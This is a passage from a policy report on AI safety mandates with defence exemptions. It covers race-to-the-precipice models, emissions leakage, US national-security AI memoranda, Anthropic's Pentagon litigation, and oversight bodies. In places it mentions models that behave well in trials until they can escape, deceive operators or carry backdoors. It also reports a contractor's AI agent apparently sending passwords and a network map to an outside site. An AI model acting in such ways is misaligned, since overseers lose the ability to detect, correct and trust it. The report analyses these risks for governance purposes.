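3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. Safety therefore costs a team speed.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

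How much safety will the teams choose? The easiest case is the one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level and one of them considers lowering its own by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that event it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

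s = µ/(e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams that compete to build AI first and can move faster by taking less care over safety. If no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level equal to µ/(n × e), up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. Here µ is the importance of capability relative to safety in deciding who wins, n is the number of teams, and e is their enmity, which is 1 when a team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent, rising to 80 per cent with five teams. If the two teams' enmity falls by half, they choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

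Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with full enmity:

| Maximum capability, µ | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

An AI race is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks with safety because it has little other hope of winning. When every team's capability is public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind.

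That result may not hold for real military races. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, rebuilt the model for two states and added luck, so the stronger state can lose. They found public knowledge riskier than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Otherwise, the benefit of learning that the rival is far behind outweighs the danger of learning that it is close. A defence ministry that wrongly believes its rival is level might therefore act more safely if it had better intelligence.

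Enmity (e) is the part of the original model most relevant to exemptions. A company that loses the race can usually find something else to sell, but a defence ministry may think a rival state's victory would be almost as bad as a disaster, which puts e close to 1. The model therefore supports the critics' claim that a government running its own frontier project would be more tempted than a company to cut safety.

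The exempt team may be less reckless than it would be without any law. Armstrong and colleagues have no regulator in their model, but one can be added by having the law force one of two teams to choose s = 1, again with µ = 1, full enmity and no knowledge of capability. The exempt team then wins with probability 1 − s²/2, so its expected payoff is s(1 − s²/2), which is highest at s ≈ 0.82. At that level, disaster follows in about 12 per cent of races, down from 50 per cent without a law. The exempt team takes more care because its rival can no longer cut safety too.

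A safety mandate can weaken an exempt project's incentive to cut safety only if it binds the team that the project is racing. A national-security project's main rival is usually in another country. A domestic mandate does not slow that rival, so the exempt project has the same reason to cut safety as before.

Some behavioural evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which people played a simplified race and chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Public evidence suggests that American government projects trail commercial ones, so this result is a reason not to assume that a less capable exempt project will be careful. However, the volunteers did not face the military command, inspections or threat of court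 martial that people on a government project might.

Theoretical results are more mixed for states that are behind. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state in only moderate rivalry with the leader holds back a risky technology unless it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

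### What happens when a rule slows only some racers

In the five-developer example, a mandate with an exemption could be worse than no mandate if it made the exempt leader more dangerous. The leader's risk would have to rise from 12 per cent to about 22 per cent before the total returned to 25.3 per cent, its level without a mandate. That is a large increase, but Gan's model shows one way a partial rule can backfire.

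Gan imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind, which makes most of its early progress by copying the leader. A rule binds only the leader, and the follower keeps racing. He calculates the chance of catastrophe under two assumptions about when the danger ends. Under the first, both countries become safe once either one builds an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, perhaps because that country uses it for defence. Under the second, each country remains dangerous until it builds such an AI itself, which is close to the formula's assumption that any one developer can cause the catastrophe.

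| Rule that binds only the leader | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if the danger lasts until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| More computing power for safety research, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| A 12-month pause in capability research, with safety research continuing | 29% | 94% |
| A monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 99% |
| A delay before researchers may use the newest models | 87% | 97% |

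The ceiling and the delay both make the leader safer when Gan considers the leader alone. But they raise the overall risk in the middle column because they slow the leader late in the race, when its models are already very capable. This gives the follower time to reach the same dangerous level after doing less safety research. Extra safety research that leaves the leader's speed unchanged does not give the follower this time.

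If the racer outside the law is almost certain to cause a catastrophe by itself, as in the right-hand column, no rule that binds only the other racer can reduce the risk much.

Gan wrote about countries, but his results also apply to a covered company and an exempt project that copies its work. If developers can use computing power that would have served customers for the alignment technique, exempting one project does limited harm to the rest of the scheme. If the technique delays the most advanced training runs for months, the exempt project has time to catch up. The direction of these effects is more believable than their size, because the starting numbers come from a scenario.

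An exempt project might slow down once its competitors did, but perhaps only partly. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tests this with three commercial laboratories. When one adopts the pace that would be best for the three as a group, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) reports more hopeful results about the spread of caution. In its simulations, developers compete with their neighbours in a network and tend to copy the more successful ones. The researchers forced a few developers to be safe permanently, starting with the best connected. Where a few developers had far more connections than the rest, this moved much of the population towards safety. In long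 races, converting the best-connected developer out of about a thousand was usually enough to convert everyone.

On that view, it matters a lot which developer a law exempts. Commercial laboratories seem to be the best-connected developers today, since agencies, start-ups and rivals all build on their models. A mandate with a defence exemption would still cover their commercial work. But a secret project doesn't have to copy anyone's caution, and the real frontier has a handful of developers rather than a thousand.

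The risk an exemption leaves also depends on where the exempt party sits in the supply chain. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a company that builds a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt it. It finds that a weak safety rule for the specialists alone can make the final products less safe than no rule would, because the builder cuts its own safety work, knowing that the law will force the specialists to make up the difference. In the paper's worked example, a rule for the builder alone helped slightly, and rules for both helped most.

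The effect may not always occur. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms and finds that a rule on the adapted products does not reduce the participants' investment in safety. Still, if a legislature must exempt someone, these results suggest that exempting the agency that adapts a model is better than exempting the company that trains it.

### The evidence from pollution rules

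Economists have studied partial regulation of pollution for much longer, and they call its main problem leakage. A rule raises costs at the plants it covers, so exempt plants can undercut them. Customers then buy more from the exempt plants, and some of the pollution moves there instead of disappearing.

The losses can be large. Fowlie (2008), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, simulated a cap on greenhouse gases from California's power stations that exempted producers in other states. This partial cap achieved about a third of the reduction of a complete cap, at more than twice the cost per ton. For European steel, *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives illustrative leakage of 25 to 30 per cent or much more, so exempt mills add at least 25 tons of emissions for every 100 that covered mills cut. Fowlie, Reguant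 and Ryan (2016), in *Market-based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, found that leakage also offsets domestic cuts in the American cement industry.

Fowlie also worked out when a partial rule is worse than none. If the covered producers are cleaner than the exempt ones, moving output to the exempt ones can raise total pollution above its unregulated level. This is much like Gan's result, in which a rule slows a relatively safe leader and a less safe follower catches up. If the exempt producers are cleaner, a partial rule can work better than a complete one. Similarly, moving work to an exempt defence laboratory would reduce the danger if the laboratory had better security and stricter testing than the companies.

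A buyer can easily switch from California electricity to Nevada electricity because the two are equally good. Switching is harder for AI developers under a European-style exemption, because they would have to give up a system's civilian sales, a large loss to accept for avoiding a few months of safety work. This is the best reason to doubt that two of the four ordinary developers in the example would move.

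However, some AI work has no civilian customers to lose. A company could describe a model that it uses only for its own research as part of a defence project, without moving any engineers or chips. Under a clause like California's, which suspends duties that conflict with a federal contract, it could keep its civilian business and obtain the exemption for one model at a time. The wording of an exemption therefore affects leakage at least as much as the cost of the technique does. If the share of training that companies do under defence contracts rose soon after a mandate took effect, that would be a warning sign.

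Exemptions are also worse for catastrophic risk than for pollution, because the parties still covered are less able to compensate for them. In *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026), a cap that covers firms but not households still reaches its overall target because the firms cut their emissions further. In the worked example, the exempt leader's 12 per cent risk would remain even if the four ordinary developers reduced theirs to zero.

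### The armed forces' own interest in control

Supporters of exemptions can reply that armed forces would use the technique anyway. If a weapon or planning system doesn't do what it is supposed to do, the commander's own soldiers may be the first to die and the operation may fail, while a company with a faulty chatbot mostly risks losing customers. An army therefore has a stronger motive than many companies to adopt a cheap, proven technique. Trump's June 2026 memorandum already requires AI in national-security work to be controllable.

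If a drone ignores commands during trials, its testers will notice and the army won't want it. But an alignment technique may be most valuable against failures that trials don't reveal, such as a model that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape its operators. An army could use a model for years without seeing any difference between the aligned version and the unaligned one, so it would have to trust the researchers' evidence, just as a company would.

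Being exposed to the harm from a failure may not be enough to make officials careful either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team loses everything it could have gained if there is a disaster, and the teams still cut safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who race no matter how large the shared catastrophe is. If an official believes that the rival will soon deploy an unsafe system regardless, holding back would lose the official's own country the prize without removing the danger. These results involve imaginary players with assumed payoffs, so they don't prove that real generals would behave this way, but they do show that we can't assume officials will be careful just because they would suffer too.

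The Manhattan Project offers evidence for both sides. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to allow time for more calculations. The scientists found the danger improbable and went ahead, although some of them worried until the first test was over. A secret wartime project therefore did investigate a possible catastrophe. But the investigation took calculations rather than a long halt, and a mistaken fear that Germany was close to a bomb pushed the project to move quickly.

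The Soviet biological-weapons programme shows that self-interest does not always make a laboratory safe enough for the people living around it. Its staff had strong reasons to contain the anthrax they worked with, but a leak in Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people.

Much therefore depends on how burdensome the technique is, and first on how long it takes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's judgment that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A technique that takes two weeks would use up little of that lead. One that takes three months would use up three quarters of a four-month lead, and many officials would refuse it. Even a six-month delay might leave the leader ahead if the rival really needed a year, but officials would have to believe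 that estimate to accept the delay, and the Manhattan Project shows how badly a government can misjudge its rival.

The loss of capability matters in the same way. A technique that makes a model slightly worse at writing code may still be acceptable because users gain reliability. If it makes a cyber-defence model clearly weaker than an adversary's attack model, the people running the network will want the unaligned version. Armstrong and colleagues' formula is consistent with this. When µ is large, cutting safety helps a team little compared with differences in skill between teams, and teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, choose complete safety even at full enmity.

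Some officials may consider any delay dangerous in itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the claim that a country becomes more secure by racing ahead without safety measures. An agency whose leaders accept that claim might reject the technique even if it imposed only a small burden.

If the worked example allows for a 50 per cent chance that the exempt leader adopts the technique voluntarily, the expected total risk falls from 15.5 to 11.1 per cent, and about 77 per cent of the mandate's benefit remains. At a 90 per cent chance, about 95 per cent of the benefit remains. The exemption is therefore much less concerning if the armed forces are very likely to adopt the technique without being required to.

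But it also matters why the ministry needs the exemption. If the technique is easy enough to use that the ministry would adopt it anyway, a duty to use it adds little burden beyond the paperwork and inspections, and any objection should be to those. Commercial developers also want products that work, so many would adopt such a technique without a law, and the mandate would matter less. The exemption does serious harm when the technique is burdensome enough that racing developers would skip it. That is also when a defence ministry's complaint about losing time to a rival is most serious.

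## Checking which safety rules apply inside defence and intelligence agencies

Whether an exempt agency would use a burdensome alignment technique depends partly on the rules it already follows. Governments that defend an exemption usually cite those rules and the people who test and inspect under them. Outsiders can check much of that claim, even when the AI systems are secret.

### A checklist for substitute oversight

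1. **Is there a written rule?** Look for a document with an owner, a date and the word "must" or "shall". A principle in a speech does not count.
2. **Does it cover loss of control as well as misuse?** Most rules on government AI concern what officials may do to people. A rule can forbid unlawful surveillance and have nothing in it about a model that copies itself onto another network.
3. **Who tests?** The best tester neither built the system nor needs it in service by a deadline.
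4. **Can the tester stop deployment?** If testers only advise, find out who decides, and whether that person has to answer the advice in writing.
5. **Who outside the agency sees the result?** It need not be the public. An auditor, a judge or a legislative committee with security clearances will do.
6. **Can one person withdraw the rule overnight?** Repealing a statute takes a legislature, while revoking a presidential memorandum takes a signature.

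For an alignment duty, the question about loss of control comes first, because even an excellent tester with the power to halt deployment is little help if nobody has asked them to test whether the model pursues its operators' goals.

### From NSM-25 to NSPM-11

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on 24 October 2024, together with a framework for how defence and intelligence agencies should govern their own AI. The framework prohibited some uses, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or taking humans out of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It classed others as high-impact, including software weapons that could rewrite themselves without human oversight. Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped build it evaluate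 it. The agency's chief AI officer could waive these steps in writing.

Most of this was about misuse, but Biden also addressed loss of control. He told the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of frontier models before release. The tests were to cover whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or automate the building of other models that could.

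Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which, as noted earlier, requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The table compares the two memoranda but covers only the part of NSPM-11 that the White House published.

| Question | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Yes, with lists of uses | Yes, in general terms, with the detail left to later documents |
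| Loss of control | Partly: some listed uses, and voluntary tests of what models can do alone | Partly: every system must be "controllable" |
| Tester | Someone in the agency who had not built the system | Not named |
| Power to stop deployment | Safeguards came before use, unless the chief AI officer waived them | None specified |
| Outside readers | Mainly officials in the executive branch | Not settled; a later policy must include reporting requirements |
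| Overnight withdrawal | Possible, and Trump did it | Possible |

Critics of NSPM-11 understate one of its strengths, which is that Trump's four requirements apply to all AI that the agencies adopt, whereas Biden's safeguards applied only to listed kinds of use. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it when needed. A model that hides what it is doing does not meet that definition, so an official who took the definition seriously could demand more evidence about alignment than Biden's framework did.

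NSPM-11 does not give this job to any such official. Trump orders "rigorous" testing without naming an independent tester. He also defines "AI incident response", which includes dealing with technical malfunctions, but no published section orders anyone to do it, though the classified annex may. Agencies must get the most advanced frontier models to their staff "without delay", which gives programme managers a clearer reason to hurry than to wait.

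Opinions of the memorandum split roughly along those lines. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses its promises on civil liberties as "lip service". Giovanni Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more favourable and welcomes the order to update military AI policies and hire more technical staff.

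NSPM-11 bars companies from disabling military AI and from making material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a command system during a battle. However, a developer that discovers after delivery that a model deceives its operators can only warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, not withdraw the model. The agency alone decides whether to stop using the model, so the quality of its own testers matters more.

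A new president can rescind safety rules set by memorandum. Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on the day he signed NSPM-11, although the replacement policy was not due for another 90 days. One of the old framework's limits survived in another form because Congress had already included it in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which a president can't revoke by memorandum. The act made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

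### The documents due in September and October 2026

Much of NSPM-11 consists of orders to write other documents. Three of these matter most for loss of control: an update to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons; the governance policy for national security systems; and standard methods for testing AI. The first two were due by 3 September 2026 and the third by 3 October.

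Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve many kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the weapons enter service, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also requires realistic testing and calls for designs that make failures less likely and less harmful.

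Directive 3000.09 is a fairly good safety rule for missiles and drones, but it leaves out autonomous cyber capabilities. A frontier model that escaped its operators would probably do so through computer networks, so an army could comply fully with the directive without ever examining that risk.

No reliable public report shows that Hegseth issued the update by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the other two documents exist. This is weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the testing methods need only be published "where appropriate" and agencies could already be using them in secret. Congress, at least, should know if the directive has changed, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing it. A committee member who wants to check the status of the rules can ask for each of the three documents by name.

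The department publishes some AI rules on time. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports on guidance that the chief information officer signed on 31 August and that took effect eight days later. But in April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without announcing the change, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Although the doctrine is unclassified, the latest public version dates from 2018.

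Bloomberg's account of the new text is a good test of the checklist. The doctrine describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it says that relying on AI alone would require unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the new chapter is about the future and the official was describing present practice. A reader who wants to know what will bind commanders in two years still has to look for a rule.

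Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an "autonomous weapon" is.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Outsiders know a good deal about one set of limits on military AI because the supplier went to court over them. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

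American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a version for national-security users. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. It used alignment training to make Claude follow human intentions more reliably. By January 2026, its usage policy allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

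Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two limits. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

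The second reason makes it harder to separate usage limits from safety. Amodei made a factual claim about how his product fails, which an independent tester could have checked. If there had been a tester both sides trusted, part of the dispute would have been about test results.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it, military or otherwise.

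The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two statutes. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum, calling Anthropic hostile and warning of hidden biases and backdoors. On 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage. Agencies were soon discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cyber capabilities, which did not help the government's case either.

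Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got opposite results.

| | California district court | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | A 2010 law on sabotage by an "adversary" | A 2018 law on manipulation by "any person" |
| Result | Anthropic won | The Pentagon won, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | Hegseth was punishing the company for its criticism, and it was not an adversary | The Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic's training would make Claude refuse military tasks |

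Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the 2018 law does not require hostile intent, so the appeals judges distinguished Lin's decision without rejecting it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions. They also excused the Pentagon's failure to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond beforehand, reasoning that these steps would not have changed the outcome.

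By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also counted past refusals against the company, although Anthropic had since resolved them. The best-known refusal involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

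Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk. Her reading seems the more natural one, because a saboteur hides what it is doing, whereas Anthropic put its limits in the contract and argued about them for months.

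On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

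The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, so other agencies can use Claude, and defence contractors can use it for unrelated business.

### Who should set the limits?

The government's central argument is about democracy. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a board that imposes humane limits today could sell the company to people who impose foolish ones.

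There is also a practical argument, which is that a commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work. In a court declaration, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. That would hardly be workable in a war. Lin found no evidence that the company sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a customer might still reasonably worry about having to make that call.

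Some of the government's public arguments are less careful. In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. According to the court record, the Pentagon's version of those terms contains only the two limits, which are narrower.

The democratic argument is a good one against vendors setting limits, but it doesn't support exempting agencies from a statute, because members of Congress are elected too. If Congress required the alignment technique in every frontier model, including those the Pentagon buys, no company would be setting the limit. The argument also gives Congress a reason to act, because "any lawful use" restrains an agency only where legislators have made some uses unlawful.

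### What a contract can protect

The dispute weakens the hope that suppliers will enforce safety through their terms of service. If a supplier can't see how a customer uses its model, its limits work only as long as the customer is willing to follow them. A large customer can also move its work to vendors that accept its terms, as the Pentagon has largely done.

Anthropic's terms still did some good, because they made a disagreement about surveillance and autonomous weapons visible to judges, senators and voters. Without the terms, the department might have settled both matters in private. But this benefit depended on Anthropic's willingness to defend its limits at great expense, and other companies may not do the same.

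The appeals court's reasoning could also affect alignment. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic's training shapes what Claude will and won't do. Any alignment technique does the same, since its purpose is to change how a model behaves. If the Pentagon came to think that a required technique made models too hesitant in combat, it might try to use the same 2018 law to exclude a supplier for using that technique.

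A court could well refuse to go that far, because the case concerned restrictions that the department had rejected, not a technique that Congress had required by statute. But until the full court rules, a developer that sells to the Pentagon has some reason to worry about training its models to behave in ways the department dislikes. A company under an alignment mandate would need protection from that kind of exclusion.

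### Who tests American systems, and who checks the testers

The California record contains the best public description of how the Pentagon tests a frontier model. Before each new Claude model enters operational use, cloud providers and the department test its security and evaluate it without Anthropic's supervision. The evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real work, then compare its answers with earlier baselines and with human responses.

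So people other than the developer do test the models. This method should catch a model that is unhelpful, inaccurate or easily confused, but it would be worse at catching one that behaves well only in trials. Michael warned in his memorandum that such a "black box" could contain hidden biases or backdoors. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so the concern, if sincere, also applies to the models of every remaining supplier.

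The Pentagon's most independent tester is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983. A major weapons programme cannot move to full production until the office has reported its findings to the defence secretary and Congress. The office cannot forbid a purchase, but its reports can embarrass officials who ignore a failed test. In December 2024 it issued a manual on testing systems that use AI.

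Five months later Hegseth cut the staff from 94 people to about 45 and ended the office's contractor support. He said a review had found duplicated work and promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Some duplication is plausible because the armed services have their own test organisations, but those organisations belong to the services that want the weapons. The strongest reporting rule applies only to major weapons programmes, and a subscription to a commercial model may never count as one.

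Civilian testers have even less authority. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, when the Commerce Department chose it to lead unclassified evaluations of national-security risks from AI. CAISI works with defence and intelligence agencies, but it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop the Pentagon from using a model. Executive Order 14409 assigns classified benchmarking of AI models' cyber skills to the NSA.

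**Inspectors general** investigate from inside a department. They can read classified files, but the defence secretary may stop a Pentagon audit that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans, and Congress must then be told. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. Inspectors general are a weaker check than their legal powers suggest if they expect to be dismissed for an unwelcome report.

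**The Government Accountability Office** (GAO) audits for Congress, so the president does not control it. It has criticised the Pentagon for lacking department-wide guidance on buying AI and for not defining its AI workforce. But it generally finds problems after they occur, and it cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

**Congressional committees** have the most power, because they can withhold money or change the law, but they often lack information. Senator Warren's request for the text of the classified-network agreements shows that even a member of the Armed Services Committee may not have seen the terms. Congress has started to ask for more. It requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029. In its defence act for 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework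 for assessing AI models, and a steering committee on more advanced systems, including artificial general intelligence. A secretary cannot abolish either body by memorandum, but can staff it poorly. A Senate bill would also require incident reports from large AI suppliers to the Pentagon.

Reports of incidents matter because a rule may fail without anyone senior knowing. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* describes an investigation that WIRED published in October 2026. According to WIRED, a contractor connected a personal AI coding agent to an unclassified Pentagon network. The agent ran there for about two months with administrator rights and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit, but did not say who conducted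 it.

If the report is right, the episode was a failure of supervision more than of alignment, because a person gave the agent its access. It still matters for the checklist because a standard clause requires the Pentagon contractors it covers to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, and nobody has publicly established whether that clause applied. The clause was written with hackers in mind and may not fit an AI agent that a contractor let in.

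On the six questions, the United States has written rules, but they only partly address loss of control. Its testers are skilled but have little power to stop anything. Several bodies outside the Pentagon could review the test results if someone shared them. A president can withdraw most of these arrangements in a day.

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. A joint service publication (JSP) is an internal order that binds the ministry and the armed forces wherever the word "must" appears. JSP 936 turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for project teams. Each main part of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and keep checking a system throughout its life. Riskier projects need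 approval from more senior people.

One of the five principles requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. This covers some failures of control, such as a drone that leaves its assigned area. The principle suits frontier models less well, because "reliable" here means performing within set limits, and nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

JSP 936 is stronger than the published part of NSPM-11 in one respect, because outsiders can find out who is responsible for AI risks. Its testing could be more independent. The Ministry of Defence has no separate AI regulator with powers like those of its aircraft and nuclear safety regulators, and the people who approve a project also want it to succeed. Parliament's Defence Committee and the National Audit Office can ask questions, but the ministry does not have to publish its risk assessments and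 can rewrite JSP 936 without a vote. JSP 936 does not bind MI5, MI6 or GCHQ, the intelligence agencies, which answer to other ministers.

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. One of them, governability, addresses loss of control more directly than most national rules do. Under it, operators should be able to detect unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But NATO has little power to enforce this principle, because each member decides what its own forces buy. NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board in 2022 to turn the principles into a certification standard, but the board cannot veto a member's weapons. In 2025 NATO bought an AI system from the American company Palantir for its own headquarters, and announced that the purchase had taken only six months.

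The European Union excluded military AI from the AI Act and has no general safety rule for it. However, the law behind the European Defence Fund denies support for lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for defensive systems, and requires an ethics check before funding. Because these conditions are set by statute, no official can quickly withdraw them. But they apply only to projects that seek money from the fund, so a ministry that pays for its own model does not have to meet them.

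## What happened when governments exempted themselves from earlier safety laws

Rules for AI inside defence and intelligence agencies are too new to have much of a safety record. But governments have kept other dangerous work outside civilian safety law for decades, and investigators have documented some of the results in detail. Five cases are especially useful: the American nuclear weapons plants, the US Navy's reactors, military flights near Washington, a British patrol aircraft, and a US Army laboratory that shipped live anthrax. The laboratory was not exempt, so its case shows what can go wrong even when the law covers the military.

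### The American nuclear weapons plants

American nuclear weapons plants regulated their own safety for about forty years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian power stations, but Congress gave it no such power over the weapons plants, which belong to the Department of Energy. Private companies ran the plants under contract. The department wrote the safety rules, checked whether the companies followed them and set the production targets, so an official who stopped a line for safety reasons made the department miss its own target.

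The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, a 1976 law that covers ordinary chemical waste, does not apply where it conflicts with the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy concluded that its weapons plants were therefore exempt from the waste law as well. In May 1983 the department disclosed that its Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had released or lost track of about two million pounds of mercury between 1950 and 1977.

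The Legal Environmental Assistance Foundation and another environmental group sued the Department of Energy, which argued, among other things, that obeying the hazardous-waste law would force it to reveal classified information. While the suit was pending, Department of Justice lawyers set out when the waste rules would not apply, such as when they conflicted with the secrecy of nuclear data or prevented the Department of Energy from doing its authorised work. Limited exceptions like these can protect secrets without exempting a whole plant.

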